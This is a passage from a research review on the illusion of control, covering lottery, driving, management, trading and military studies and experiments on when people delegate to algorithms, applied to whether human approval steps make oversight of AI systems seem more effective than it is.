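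Klusowski and colleagues did find a small effect when they asked people for exact probabilities. In a lottery with three boxes, people who had chosen their box gave it a 35.6% chance of winning on average, while people who had been assigned one said 32.1%. A chosen box therefore seemed 1.1 times as likely to win as an assigned one, far below the factor of 4.4 that Langer's prices would imply.

Even this gap need not mean that choosing changed anyone's mind. Imagine that a quarter of participants believe from the start that the middle box has a 50% chance of winning and each of the others 25%, while everyone else gives all three a third. If they can choose, the believers take the middle box, and the average estimate for a chosen box is

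0.25 × 50% + 0.75 × 33.3% = 37.5%

If the experimenter assigns boxes at random, participants who think the middle box is the best bet get it only a third of the time, and average confidence stays at 33.3%. Participants who choose their own box look more confident than those assigned one, although nobody's beliefs have changed.

The last two experiments separated these possibilities by asking some people for their estimates before they had a box. If choosing creates an illusion, people should give their favourite box a higher chance of winning after they have chosen, but the estimates were no higher. In the first of these experiments, the average for the favourite was 39.9% before anyone had a box and 38.4% after a choice, and in the second it was 38.0% and 37.3%. About 30% of participants gave the boxes unequal chances before they had one, although they had been told that all were equally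 likely to win.

*Illusion of Control or Passive Superstition* (Monson, James and colleagues, 2024) repeated the final experiment with 3,064 people, excluding anyone who failed a comprehension check. Among participants who had chosen a box, 22.0% gave the boxes unequal chances, compared with 22.2% of those assigned a box and 20.7% of those who answered beforehand. Unlike the earlier study, this one also used a statistical method that can measure support for the absence of an effect. The data were 50 times as likely if choosing a box made no difference, compared with being assigned one, as they were if it did. Superstition, measured by agreement with statements such as "Your birthday affects your destiny," and symptoms of problem gambling both predicted unequal estimates, but merely having gambled in the past year did not.

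Clark and Wohl accept that choosing by itself has very little effect, but wonder whether this finding refutes a straw man. Outside the laboratory, people choose lottery numbers that mean something to them, such as family birthdays, and the choice lets them act on beliefs they already hold. Klusowski and colleagues and Monson and colleagues both say their results do not rule out an effect of familiarity, competition or involvement. All their experiments were brief and offered prizes of a few dollars at most, so they cannot show what happens to someone who makes thousands of choices over a year.

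Many older studies had different results. Filippin and Crosetto cite a meta-analysis by Presson and Benassi (1996) as evidence that psychologists had found robust effects across many designs. But if experimenters infer belief from prices or willingness to trade, an average across their results will still reflect liking and regret as well as belief. The average will also be too high if journals were more willing to publish studies that found an effect. The large preregistered experiments deserve more weight on the narrow question of choice.

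### When people have real control

In tasks where participants have no control, the right answer is zero. If they cannot give a negative answer, every mistake is an overestimate, so a group of people who are merely unsure will appear to have an illusion of control. A larger sample does not remove this bias.

Gino, Sharek and Moore (2011), in *Keeping the illusion of control under control*, varied how much control people had. Collins, in *The illusion of the illusion of control*, describes the task, in which participants clicked a mouse to change the colour of a screen. They tended to overestimate their control when clicking worked 0% or 15% of the time, and underestimated it when clicking worked 85% of the time. They judged accurately when it worked every time.

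Gino and colleagues explain these results by proposing that people estimate their control imperfectly. For example, an unsure person might give 60% of the weight to the evidence and 40% to a middling guess of 50%. That person would estimate actual control of 15% as 29%, and actual control of 85% as 71%. The same uncertainty would therefore lead people to overestimate low control and underestimate high control. This model wrongly predicts an estimate of 80% when control is complete, perhaps because people have little doubt about their control when the mouse never fails.

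Other researchers have raised doubts about the data in several of Gino's papers, and the website Many Co-Authors records who handled the data in her joint work. Moore states there that Gino handled all the data files for this paper and that he never had access to the raw data. He also reports that a direct replication of the second of the paper's three studies "largely" reproduced the original results. The finding that people overestimate low control and underestimate high control therefore has some independent support, but less than three published studies would normally provide.

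### From games of chance to supervision

The findings that have held up support a much narrower claim than the textbook one that people see control everywhere. Simply having a choice has little or no effect on people's expectations. Early success raises them somewhat, and so does seeing an outcome coincide with one's own action. People who cannot easily tell how much control they have seem to overestimate it when it is low and underestimate it when it is high.

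If reviewers of AI systems behave in the same way, those who catch the smallest share of errors will overestimate their control the most. The finance official who stops one harmful order in six would overestimate the share she stops, while a reviewer who stops nine in ten might underestimate it and be too reluctant to delegate. This is a conjecture, because estimating how often a mouse click works is much simpler than estimating how many errors one has missed.

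The official's experience would also give her very little help. Count an outcome as good if an order freezes no innocent person's account. Without her, 234 of the day's 240 orders would turn out well, or 97.5%. With her, 235 do, or 97.9%. Leaving aside correct orders that she refuses, her ΔP is the share of harmful orders multiplied by her catch rate:

ΔP = p × c = 0.025 × 1/6 ≈ 0.004

Even a perfect reviewer would have a ΔP of only 0.025. Reviewing an AI system that is usually right therefore resembles pressing a button when the light is nearly always on. Good outcomes follow almost everything the reviewer does, and she never sees what happens on days when nobody reviews the orders. Laboratory participants learned after each trial whether the light had come on, but an official may never learn that an account she helped to freeze belonged to an innocent person.

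The comparison is weak in other respects. An experienced official has some skill, so her belief in it is partly correct, whereas someone calling coin tosses has none. Her work also lasts for months, and she can discuss it with colleagues. Most laboratory participants were students or online volunteers, though researchers have also related traders' scores on a similar task to their job performance. Some earlier studies found a weaker illusion of control when more money was at stake, so people may judge their control more carefully in serious matters. This may not apply to a reviewer who has little at stake personally, even when the stakes for other people are very large.

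Clark and Wohl describe two cases that more closely resemble an approval or stop button. Some slot machines have a button that stops the spinning reels, although the machine determines the result as soon as the reels start spinning. Many gamblers still report a compelling sense that they caused a win when they use it. In the other case, patients with panic disorder breathed air enriched with carbon dioxide, which can provoke intense anxiety. Experimenters gave some of them a dial and said it could reduce the carbon dioxide. The dial did nothing, but the patients who had it felt less anxious and had fewer symptoms of panic.

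The patients believed in the dial because someone in authority had told them it worked, not because they had deceived themselves about their skill or misread a coincidence. A reviewer whose employer tells her that her approval keeps the system safe is in much the same position. She could have an illusion of control even if she did not generally overrate herself.

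## Perceived control and risk judgment among drivers, managers, traders and officers

An official who thinks her approval keeps an AI system safe has a reason to delegate more to it if that belief makes the system seem less dangerous to her. Road-safety researchers have studied the link between perceived control and perceived risk most directly, because they can compare drivers with passengers. Research on people with authority over others relies mostly on interviews, questionnaires and hypothetical scenarios.

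### Drivers and passengers

In 1993 the psychologist Frank McKenna asked people to compare their chance of having a road accident with the average person's, both as a driver and as a passenger. They rated themselves safer than average as drivers but not as passengers. General optimism would have made them feel safer in both roles, so McKenna attributed the difference to an illusion of control. DeJoy (1989), in *The Optimism Bias and Traffic Accident Risk Perception*, had also traced drivers' optimism to an exaggerated sense of control over events.

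The comparison does not quite separate control from confidence in one's own skill. A passenger who knows nothing about the driver should expect average danger, while someone who believes she drives well should expect less when she is driving. That confidence could therefore explain the whole gap. The same problem arises with people who review AI decisions, because their control over errors depends largely on their skill at finding them.

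Horswill and McKenna, in *The effect of perceived control on risk taking* (1999), tested whether feeling in control changes what people choose to do. They showed traffic videos to 96 drivers and told half to imagine they were driving and half to imagine they were passengers. Those who imagined driving chose significantly faster speeds. The two groups did not differ significantly in their choices about following distance, gaps in traffic or overtaking.

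Because the researchers assigned the roles, this is better evidence of cause than a survey would be. But if there were no real effect, four independent measures would still have about a 19% chance of producing at least one significant result at the usual 5% level. The result for speed is fairly good evidence, but there is little sign that feeling in control makes people more reckless in general.

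In *The influence of desire for control on drivers' risk-taking behaviour*, Hammond and Horswill found that drivers who like being in control chose faster speeds and were willing to pull out into smaller gaps. People who like control may simply like speed as well, and wanting control is different from believing one has it.

*The role of control in risk perception on rural roads* (2020) made the comparison on real roads. Thirteen people drove a 180 km route and rated the risk at 13 points, ten rated the same points as passengers, and another 14 rated them from video. The drivers gave the lowest ratings and the people watching video gave the highest. This is consistent with control making a road feel safer, although in groups this small a few nervous people could shift an average. The results also suggest that people judge risk differently on video, which is a reason to be cautious about Horswill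 and McKenna's method. Control does not always lead to riskier choices. In experiments on taking bends, people who controlled the car's speed chose to go more slowly than passengers who were judging the driver's speed.

Doğan (2006), in *Illusion of Control, Optimism Bias and Their Relationship to Risk-Taking Behaviors*, asked 307 Turkish drivers to rate risks as if they were driving and as if they were passengers, and used the difference to measure their illusion of control. Drivers with a stronger illusion reported more accidents. However, the illusion need not have caused the accidents, because people who drive a lot have more chances to crash and more reason to feel confident driving.

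It is also unclear whether experience improves drivers' judgment of risk. Doğan found that young and novice drivers estimated their risk more realistically than other drivers did, but *Perceived invulnerability in traffic* (2025) describes biases in risk judgment as especially common among young or inexperienced drivers.

The association between control and optimism extends beyond driving. In *Perceived Control and the Optimistic Bias*, Klein and Helweg-Larsen combined 27 samples and found that people who felt more control over a negative future event were more inclined to think it would happen to others rather than to them. The strength of the relationship varied with participants' nationality, whether they were students, and how researchers measured the bias.

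People also judge whole categories of hazard partly by how controllable they seem. Doğan recounts research from the late 1970s in which a perceived lack of control went together with dread, fatal consequences and catastrophic potential, and people saw hazards with these features as riskier. An approval step might therefore make an AI system less frightening and make it seem less likely to fail. But because these features tend to occur together, such ratings cannot isolate the effect of perceived control.

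### Managers who expect to change the odds

March and Shapira, in *Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking* (1987), compared how executives thought about risk with what decision theory recommends. The executives paid little attention to probability estimates and sharply distinguished taking risks from gambling. A gambler has to accept the odds, but managers tend to think they can influence the outcome after making a risky choice, and they see doing so as part of their job. Shapira, in *Risk Taking*, later surveyed 700 managers about their attitudes to risk and their past decisions. He found that they worried more about the size of a possible loss than about its likelihood, and that they did not see risk as inherent in a situation.

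Managers are often right to believe that they can reduce a project's risk. A manager can cut a failing project's budget, replace its leader or cancel it, and an estimate that ignores these options would overstate the danger. She has an illusion of control only if she expects to rescue more projects than she could. March and Shapira's findings show how managers think about risk, but not how often they misjudge their own influence.

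The distinction between risk-taking and gambling seems to me especially relevant to AI. If reviewers rarely change an outcome, an organisation that delegates to AI is much closer to gambling, because the outcome depends mostly on how the system behaves. An approval step or a stop button still makes the delegation look like a risk that managers can keep under control.

Inattention to probability could make matters worse. An executive who mainly asks whether a ruinous loss is possible may never consider the reviewers' catch rate. If she hears that a person approves every action and concludes that disaster is impossible, she has in effect assumed a catch rate of 100%. Another executive might fix on the worst case and refuse to delegate, however good the reviewers were.

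### Does power create the illusion?

The people who decide whether to adopt an AI system usually have power over others, and power may inflate their sense of control. The Association for Psychological Science's *Power and the Illusion of Control* describes four experiments that Nathanael Fast, Deborah Gruenfeld and colleagues published in 2009. In some, participants recalled a time when they had power over someone or someone had power over them. In another, they played the role of a manager or a subordinate. Participants who felt powerful thought they had more control over outcomes that nobody in their position could influence. This sense of control partly explained why they were also more optimistic, had higher self-esteem and were more ready to act.

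In an experiment that rewarded people for predicting the roll of a die, those who had recalled being powerful were more eager to roll it themselves. They may have had a mild preference for rolling, like the one Charness and Gneezy found, rather than a belief that they could control the result. The effect of power on optimism is harder to explain as a preference.

Researchers disagree about how well the recall method works. Mayiwar and Lai (2019) repeated a different experiment on power with 295 participants, compared with 113 in the original. They found no effect of power on participants' readiness to pursue rewards and take action, and its effects on stereotyping were considerably weaker than in the original. *Social and Personal Power*, a reply by the original researchers, argued that the new data largely supported their conclusions and attributed the weaker results to an unreliable measure.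 Lammers et al. propose that the effect of recalling power depends partly on how easily the memory comes to mind.

This is a reason to be less confident in Fast's finding about illusory control, though not a direct test of it, because two of the experiments behind the finding used the recall method. The role-playing experiment avoids this problem, but its participants had power only briefly. An executive who has spent 20 years seeing her instructions carried out wrongly may have a much better idea of the limits of her power.

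### Traders

Fenton-O'Creevy and colleagues, in *Trading on illusions* (2003), gave 107 traders from four organisations a computer task that measured the illusion of control, then compared the scores with how well each trader did at work. Traders with a stronger illusion received lower ratings from their managers and earned less in total.

These measures come from the traders' actual jobs rather than a laboratory. Their agreement is notable because a strong illusion of control might be expected to raise pay. A trader who underestimates danger may take larger positions, which could earn a larger bonus in a good year.

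The association does not show that the illusion caused the poor performance. Traders who are bad at learning from feedback might do badly both on the computer task and in the market. Pay also depends on seniority and on which market a trader works in. More importantly for the question of delegation, the association with performance does not show that the illusion is linked to perceived risk. A trader could lose money because she overestimates her influence on prices and still judge her positions to be dangerous.

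Research on currency dealers gives little support to the idea that the market removes people with such biases or teaches them better, at least for the related bias of overconfidence. Experienced dealers were about as overconfident as inexperienced ones.

### Near misses

Experience can also make people feel safer than they should. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, define a near miss as an event in which chance helped prevent a failure. They argue that managers count such events as successes and so feel safer afterwards, even when the calculated probability of failure has not changed.

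Their experiments, some of them with NASA staff, supported both parts of this argument. People judged near misses much as they judged successes. In another experiment, all participants saw data on the chance of failure before making a decision about a simulated space mission. Those who had also read about earlier near misses made riskier choices.

It can be rational to lower a risk estimate somewhat after a near miss. Suppose an engineer thinks that a vehicle has either a 10% or a 40% chance of failing on each trip, and considers the two equally likely, so her overall estimate is 25%. After three trips without a failure, the lower figure is more likely, so her estimate should fall to about 17%. But if she already has reliable data that put the chance at 25%, three successful trips should hardly change it. Dillon and Tinsley therefore gave the failure data to both groups, so that the near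 misses would add little information about the odds.

Professional expertise may not prevent people from feeling safer after a near miss. Occupational Health & Safety's *Study Finds Disaster Near-Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* (2011) describes later studies by Dillon, Tinsley and a colleague that included risk professionals and members of the public. After near misses involving floods or hurricanes, people took fewer precautions, such as evacuating or buying flood insurance.

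However, near losses do not always change how people value a risk. *Near-losses in insurance markets* (Heinrich, Seifert and Then, 2019) separated people's private valuation of a risk from their behaviour in a market where they had to anticipate what others would do. Near losses changed the supply of insurance and the demand for it, but not individual valuations. People in a market may respond to a near loss because they expect others to respond, even if their own view of the danger has not changed.

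Organisations that oversee AI face a version of this problem. Suppose the finance official approves an order to freeze an innocent person's account, but the order fails because it contains an outdated account number. Nobody is harmed, and the ministry may log the day as uneventful. But the official missed the error, so the case should count as a failure when the ministry estimates the catch rate. If the ministry counts it as a success, its estimate will rise when it should fall. Tinsley has since written that organisations could use near misses to prevent disasters but often do not, which she attributes sometimes to dysfunctional leadership and sometimes to more basic psychology.

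These experiments show that a lucky escape can cause people to take more risk, but not that it does so by making them feel more in control. A manager might feel safer after a near miss because she thinks the equipment is sturdier than the data suggest, without crediting herself for the escape.

### Do officers trust AI more when a person oversees it?

Since 2023, researchers have asked military officers more directly how human control affects their views of AI. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, the group from which the military will draw its future generals and admirals. Each officer read nine descriptions of an AI-enabled technology in an imaginary war. The descriptions randomly varied nine features, including how accurate the technology was, how independently it operated, and how many civilians died. After each description,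 officers rated their trust in the technology, and Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

| Change in the description | Change in trust |
|---|---:|
| Full autonomy instead of shared control | −0.09 |
| Maximum precision instead of moderate precision | +0.11 |
| International regulation instead of none | +0.09 |
| Intelligence collection instead of strikes | +0.07 |
| The most civilian deaths instead of the fewest | −0.31 |

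Because the descriptions of the systems varied at random, they caused the differences in officers' trust. Average trust was 0.68 under shared control and 0.59 under full autonomy. Human control mattered, but this difference of 0.09 is only about a third of a point on the five-point scale the officers used, and the number of civilian deaths mattered more than three times as much. Officers also trusted systems under manual control less than systems under shared control, which suggests that they did not simply want as much human control as possible.

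The officers' comments suggest that they wanted human involvement for more than one reason. One insisted that AI should not make the final decision to proceed. Another wanted accuracy above 95% for strike systems "without a human to hold accountable". That officer treated high accuracy as a partial substitute for a person, and valued the person at least partly as someone who would answer for the result. A human approver can satisfy a wish for accountability without catching many errors.

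The sample limits how far these results apply. It consisted of nearly 100 officers who were not representative of the US military, according to an article by Lushenko for West Point's Modern War Institute. He also surveyed nearly 500 officer cadets at other American institutions. The cadets trusted the technologies more than the senior officers did and were more willing to accept lower accuracy, especially when a system contributed a great deal to the mission.

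Officers' support for adopting a system can also differ from their trust in it. In a separate experiment, described in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (2023), Lushenko varied whether humans or machines supervised the technology and whether it helped with battlefield tactics or overall strategy. In strategic decisions, machine supervision reduced trust by 18.8% compared with a baseline description, while human supervision reduced it by 10.5%. Officers most supported machine supervision of battlefield tactics, but they did not trust it to the same degree.

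Lushenko suggests that officers expect such systems to shorten the time between finding a target and attacking it, which military leaders regard as essential against a strong opponent. The officers may also feel obliged to support a kind of warfare they dislike. Either explanation fits poorly with the idea that people delegate to AI because they feel in control of it. Some of these officers seem willing to accept less human control because they expect speed to give them a military advantage.

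Other military respondents have been stricter. One participant in *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* (2023), a survey of subject-matter experts, wanted a human component in every decision that could lead to injury or death. Military institutions have often responded to such concerns by promising "meaningful human control". Balis and O'Neill, in a paper for the British defence institute RUSI, call this the traditional way of building confidence in military AI, but they consider it no longer adequate and warn that more human oversight will not prevent misuse.

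*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public opinion surveys, suggests that human oversight may matter less to public acceptance of military AI than earlier researchers thought. In one American experiment from 2015, support for autonomous weapons was 61% when they were described as effective protection for US soldiers, and 41% when they were described as offensive and no more effective than the alternatives. People can apparently be persuaded to support a weapon that operates without human control if they are told it will protect soldiers.

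Officers' answers about weapons may be a poor guide to the decisions of civilian officials and executives, who face different laws and penalties for failure. A hospital director choosing a diagnostic system, for instance, has no enemy forcing her to act within seconds.

### From stated trust to actual choices

Researchers seldom observe senior people making a real decision to delegate. Lushenko's officers rated hypothetical technologies, and Shapira's managers described their own attitudes and past choices. Researchers also tend to recruit officers who are attending a course, as in *Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence*, which draws on surveys of Finnish General Staff students in 2023 and 2025. Real procurement decisions are rare and often secret, and researchers cannot randomly vary whether a defence ministry believes it can shut a system down.

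In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) measured how future officers responded to AI advice. They asked 236 West Point cadets to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, then in most rounds gave them advice from either an AI system or a human analyst and let them change their answer. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022.

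In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public, including trials in which the advice was correct. When Kahn and colleagues counted only trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, the rates were about 8% and 18%. Average scores for trust in AI were nearly the same, 0.61 for cadets and 0.59 for the public, so stated trust alone would have done little to predict the difference in behaviour.

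Training may explain why the cadets did better, but the experiment cannot establish this because attendance at West Point was not randomly assigned. The cadets were also better at the task from the start. In practice rounds they identified 77% of aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52%, barely better than guessing. The adjusted comparison accounts for practice scores but may not account for every difference in ability or motivation.

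Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested as when told that testing was still under way. Whether the adviser was an AI system or a person made little difference. This is encouraging, because evidence of testing is a better reason to follow advice than the adviser's identity. But every participant who received advice kept the final decision, so the experiment could not show whether this control made anyone more willing to use the system.

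## Experiments on what makes people delegate to AI

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) tested whether people would accept an imperfect forecasting algorithm if they could correct it. The researchers gave some participants this control and withheld it from others to see whether it made people more willing to use the algorithm. In earlier work, they had found that most people would use an algorithm if they knew nothing about its record, but tended to abandon it once they had seen it make mistakes, even if they had also seen it beat a human forecaster.

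### A forecast that people could adjust

In the first experiment, 288 people in a university laboratory predicted the percentile ranks of 20 real high-school students on a maths test. They saw nine facts about each student. A statistical model used the same nine facts, and the researchers told everyone that its predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Participants could earn a bonus of up to $5 for accuracy.

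Before making any forecasts, participants in three of the four groups chose between using the model for all 20 students and relying entirely on themselves. If they chose the model, the first group had to use its forecasts unchanged, the second could move each forecast up or down by as much as 10 percentiles, and the third could overrule 10 of the 20. The fourth group didn't have to choose, and could use the model's forecasts however they liked. The second experiment, with 816 online participants and bonuses of up to 50 cents, varied how far participants could adjust the model's forecasts.

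| What people could do with the model's forecasts | Chose the model, first experiment | Chose the model, second experiment |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 32% | 47% |
| Overrule 10 of the 20 | 73% | – |
| Adjust each by up to 10 percentiles | 76% | 71% |
| Adjust each by up to 5 percentiles | – | 71% |
| Adjust each by up to 2 percentiles | – | 68% |

Being able to adjust the forecasts made people much more willing to use the model, but how much they could adjust them made no detectable difference. The second experiment had about 200 people in each group, too few to reliably detect a difference of several percentage points.

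Adjusting the model's forecasts by 2 percentiles could do little to improve accuracy and nothing to raise the bonus. Moving every forecast by the full amount in the right direction would have cut the average error from 17.5 to 15.5 at most, and both errors earned 20 cents. A limit of 10 percentiles could have cut the error to 7.5 and doubled the bonus to 40 cents. People who chose the model because they expected to improve on it should therefore have cared about the limit. Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people wanted some control over the outcome but cared little about how much.

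This is the closest experimental evidence for the third step of the argument, that visible means of control make people delegate more. But it is not evidence of an illusion of control, because participants had to type out the rule before choosing and so knew how little they could change. The groups also gave similar answers afterwards about how accurate and trustworthy the model was. People may simply have disliked giving up all say over the result.

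People were also more willing to use a person's forecasts when they could adjust them. In an experiment with 2,014 people, some participants could use the forecasts of someone who had done the task before. Letting them adjust these forecasts by up to 5 percentiles raised the share who chose them from 21% to 41%. For the algorithm's forecasts, the share rose from 46% to 69%.

### When a little control improves decisions

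The extra delegation helped in these experiments because the model forecast better than the participants did. In a third experiment, 818 people made ten forecasts using an assigned method, learned how well they had done, and then chose a method for ten more. In the second round, people who relied on their own judgment missed by 24.5 percentiles on average. Those who used the model unaltered missed by 18.2, those who could adjust it by up to 10 percentiles missed by 17.9, and those who could adjust it freely missed by 20.3. Participants chose their own methods in this round, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

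In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, *Wharton's Cade Massey and Joseph Simmons discuss how to overcome 'algorithm aversion'*, Simmons said that people tend to make an algorithm's forecasts worse when they adjust them, but that allowing only slight adjustments limits the damage.

The third experiment also suggests that people who have had some control become more willing to give it up. Among those who could adjust the forecasts in the first round, 30% chose to use the model with no adjustments in the second, compared with 12% of those who could not. Feedback may explain part of this gap, because the people without control had made no forecasts of their own and so never learned how badly they would have done.

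Massey described something similar at schools that used a model to help rank applicants. Staff were sceptical at first, but over time they came to follow the model almost entirely, even though they could still change its rankings as much as they wanted.

Simmons expected the same psychology to apply to self-driving cars. He predicted that people would be more willing to ride in one if it had some difficult and unusual way to take control, even if they knew nobody had ever needed it. His example is much closer to a stop button than an adjustable forecast is, but he had not tested the prediction.

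### Attempts to repeat the result

Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues ran a preregistered version with 280 online participants, who predicted how many bicycles people would rent in a given hour (*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, 2025). The model's predictions were off by 80 bicycles on average. When participants had to accept its predictions unchanged, 51.1% chose to use the model, compared with 73.9% when they could adjust the predictions by up to 50 bicycles. This 23-percentage-point difference is almost the same as in the second experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues.

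Some participants also saw graphs of how the model used the weather and the time of day. Of these, 63.9% chose the model, compared with 60.2% of those who did not. The difference was not statistically significant, but the sample was too small to rule out a modest effect. Participants saw the graphs only once and may not have studied them.

An adjustment of 50 bicycles is large when the average error is 80. The replication therefore supports the finding that people prefer a model they can adjust, but it did not test whether a trivial adjustment would be enough. Some participants also had real control over their accuracy. Sixty-eight beat the model, and all but one of them had seen its predictions.

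In *The Challenges and Opportunities in Overcoming Algorithm Aversion in Human-AI Collaboration*, Cheng and Chouldechova (2022) compared outcome control, which lets people change a model's predictions, with process control, which gives them a say in how the model is built. In a later account of this work, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Cheng reports that the results only partly confirmed the earlier findings on outcome control. Letting people choose the type of algorithm made them more willing to use it, but letting them change its inputs did not. Giving people both kinds of control did not make them more willing to use the algorithm than giving them only one.

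The result for choosing an algorithm may matter to organisations that buy AI systems. A ministry that picks and configures a model influences the system, but this will not help an official stop a particular mistake later. Taking part in the design could therefore make the ministry more willing to delegate without making officials any better at catching the system's mistakes.

### How people weigh control against benefits

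Control is only one reason people accept a decision-maker, and they may care more about results. Three preregistered experiments with 1,192 British participants varied how much control people had and how good the expected result was. Participants imagined that either an algorithm or a human expert was investing their money or choosing someone for them to date. Having the final say raised acceptance of the decision by 0.7 to 0.9 points on a seven-point scale, and a better expected result raised it by 0.5 to 1.1. Whether the decision came from an algorithm or a person made little difference.

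Schaap and Bosse (2025), in *Beyond algorithm aversion*, followed these up with three experiments of about 210 people each. This time participants compared an algorithm and a human expert side by side. Each offered participants either the final say or no say, and either a higher or a lower benefit. The table shows how much preference for the algorithm increased, again on a seven-point scale, when it offered more say or a higher benefit.

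| Decision | Higher benefit | Final say |
|---|---:|---:|
| Imaginary investment | +2.4 | +0.5 |
| Investment of a real £1 | +2.0 | no significant effect |
| Imaginary dating service | +1.3 | +1.7 |

In the investment experiments, people were quite willing to give up control for a better return, but the offers were very unequal, with one promising a profit of 21% and the other 3%. The dating services claimed to be 95% or 75% accurate, which is a proportionally smaller gap, so the results cannot show that people value control more in dating than in finance. Control might have mattered much more to investors if they had chosen between returns of 10% and 9%.

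In the experiment with real money, participants with control had one button to go ahead with the investment and another to cancel it and keep the £1. Someone who believed the promised return had little reason to cancel. People may have sensibly ignored this control because it was nearly useless to them. That is hard to reconcile with the forecasting experiments, in which a nearly useless adjustment was enough to persuade many people to use the model. The results may differ because the forecasters were choosing between the model and their own judgment, whereas the investors had to hand the decision to somebody either way.

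If institutions behave the same way, an approval step will have the most influence when they decide whether to automate a task at all. It may have less influence when they compare two systems and one performs much better. No experiment has tested this with institutions.

### The case that people delegate too little

An approval step that encourages delegation is useful if people would otherwise keep too many decisions for themselves, and there is good evidence that they often do. Bartling and colleagues compared gambles with and without the right to decide, and found that the large majority of participants valued that right beyond what it could earn them. They suggest this may explain why managers value power and why organisations often find it so difficult to reassign authority. Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) call a similar preference the "control premium."

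*On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* (Ferreira, 2024) tested three possible motives in France and Japan: independence from other people, power over them, and self-reliance. In both countries, only self-reliance had a significant effect. If people want to rely on themselves, it is surprising that an adjustment of 2 percentiles satisfied so many of them, because the model still determined nearly all of the result. They may not have thought about how much of the result would be theirs, or they may have objected to an all-or-nothing choice, a framing Simmons advises organisations to avoid.

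The wish to keep a decision can easily look like distrust of AI. In *Delegating in the Age of AI*, Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2025) used two laboratory experiments, one on hiring and one on forecasting, to measure how willing the same people were to delegate to an AI agent and to a human one. They paid participants according to their decisions. Participants delegated too little to both agents, even when they knew that the agents performed better than they did, but they were more willing to delegate to the AI than to the human. Without the human agent for comparison, their reluctance to delegate to the AI would have suggested an aversion to algorithms.

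Other studies have reached different conclusions about whether people prefer human help. *Humans' Use of AI Assistance*, published in *Management Science*, found that participants strongly preferred a human assistant to an AI when they earned money for doing well, even if the AI had outperformed the person. When participants instead started with money and lost some of it for doing badly, they delegated to both at similar rates. The proposed explanation is that the prospect of a loss made people more aware of the situation.

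Many high-stakes decisions are about avoiding losses, so officials might be less biased against AI than people who are trying to win a bonus. But the participants were protecting their own money, while a finance official who freezes an innocent person's account may lose nothing herself.

*Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which people judged whether answers to economics questions were correct. Participants did not favour answers from human economists over those from chatbots. Judging an answer does not require giving up a decision, so people could still be reluctant to delegate.

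People who keep the final decision can also be too cautious about individual pieces of advice. In the aircraft-identification experiment by Kahn and colleagues, West Point cadets rejected correct advice 44.4% of the time and members of the public 45.1%. Both groups made this mistake significantly more often than they accepted wrong advice. The cadets were much less likely than the public to follow wrong advice, but they were no better at accepting correct advice.

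### Trust and control in government AI

Citizens may also feel differently about AI than the officials who operate it do. In a preregistered survey experiment, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, showed about 1,200 people in the United Kingdom descriptions of how the government handles taxes, welfare claims and bail decisions. In some descriptions, people did the work, while in others AI did routine parts of it, with clear benefits.

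The benefits of AI raised average trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71, but people's average sense of losing control also rose, from 4.14 to 4.50 on a seven-point scale. Trust therefore increased while perceived control fell, which is good evidence that they are different things. A government that measured only trust would have missed the fall in perceived control.

Other versions described the same benefits but added a paragraph about one of three drawbacks: the government might become unable to manage without AI, people might be unable to challenge the AI's decisions, or nobody might be able to see how the AI reached them. Each of these paragraphs raised people's sense of losing control to about 5.4 and lowered trust below its level for human administration. Between 65.6% and 70.5% of people who read one wanted the government to use less AI.

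This fits the idea that people support delegation less when they think it would be hard to correct or reverse. However, the extra paragraphs also described other drawbacks, such as privacy concerns, so control may not explain the whole effect. The researchers measured perceived control by asking whether the country was losing control over important government decisions and whether anonymous forces were making decisions that affected people's lives. These questions concern citizens' influence over the state. An official who approves every order could feel in control of an AI system even if the people whose accounts it freezes feel they have no control.

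Wuttke and colleagues warn that AI in government could fail because of its early success. Efficiency gains would lead to wider use, which would make the loss of control more obvious. They approximated this future by telling people about the drawbacks, but people who live with such systems may get used to them or learn to object to different things.

### When control leads to too much delegation

A control feature that increases delegation can be good or bad, depending on how the AI would compare with the old procedure if nobody corrected it. The forecasting model was better than people on its own, so an option to adjust it helped even when the adjustments were poor. Similarly, if an organisation's AI makes fewer costly errors than its staff, an approval step that catches nothing could still help by making people willing to use the system. The organisation would only need to avoid counting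 that step as a safeguard when it estimates the risk.

The result is different if the AI is worth using only because people correct it. Suppose, with invented figures, that an old procedure loses an average of $100 per decision and an AI system would lose $300 without oversight. Managers expect reviewers to catch 80% of the losses, which would reduce the AI's average loss to $60. If reviewers catch only 40%, the average is $180, which is $80 more per decision than under the old procedure. If adding an approval step raises the share of decisions that go to the AI from 47% to 68%, as the smallest adjustment did in the forecasting experiment, 210 more of every 1,000 decisions would go to the AI, adding $16,800 in losses.

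*Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) reports an online experiment in which 292 people chose between recommendations from an algorithm and from an equally accurate person. They chose the algorithm 66% of the time, and that share rose by 7 percentage points when they could monitor and adjust the recommendations. But letting participants make adjustments made decisions less accurate, because they were less likely to intervene when the recommendations were at their worst.

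A good average record may not make an organisation safer, since a few rare errors can account for most of its losses. The forecasting experiments could not show this, because errors in them were frequent and fairly small, and none could cost more than a few dollars.

Small stakes limit nearly all of this research. The largest bonus in the original forecasting experiments was $5, and the investors risked £1. Most participants were students or online volunteers, who did not have to answer to a superior or explain a failure to the public. Dietvorst and colleagues say that a study of professional forecasters would be especially informative. An official with a career to protect might insist on more effective control than a 2-percentile adjustment. She might also welcome an approval step that has very little effect, if it lets her ministry say that a person was in charge.

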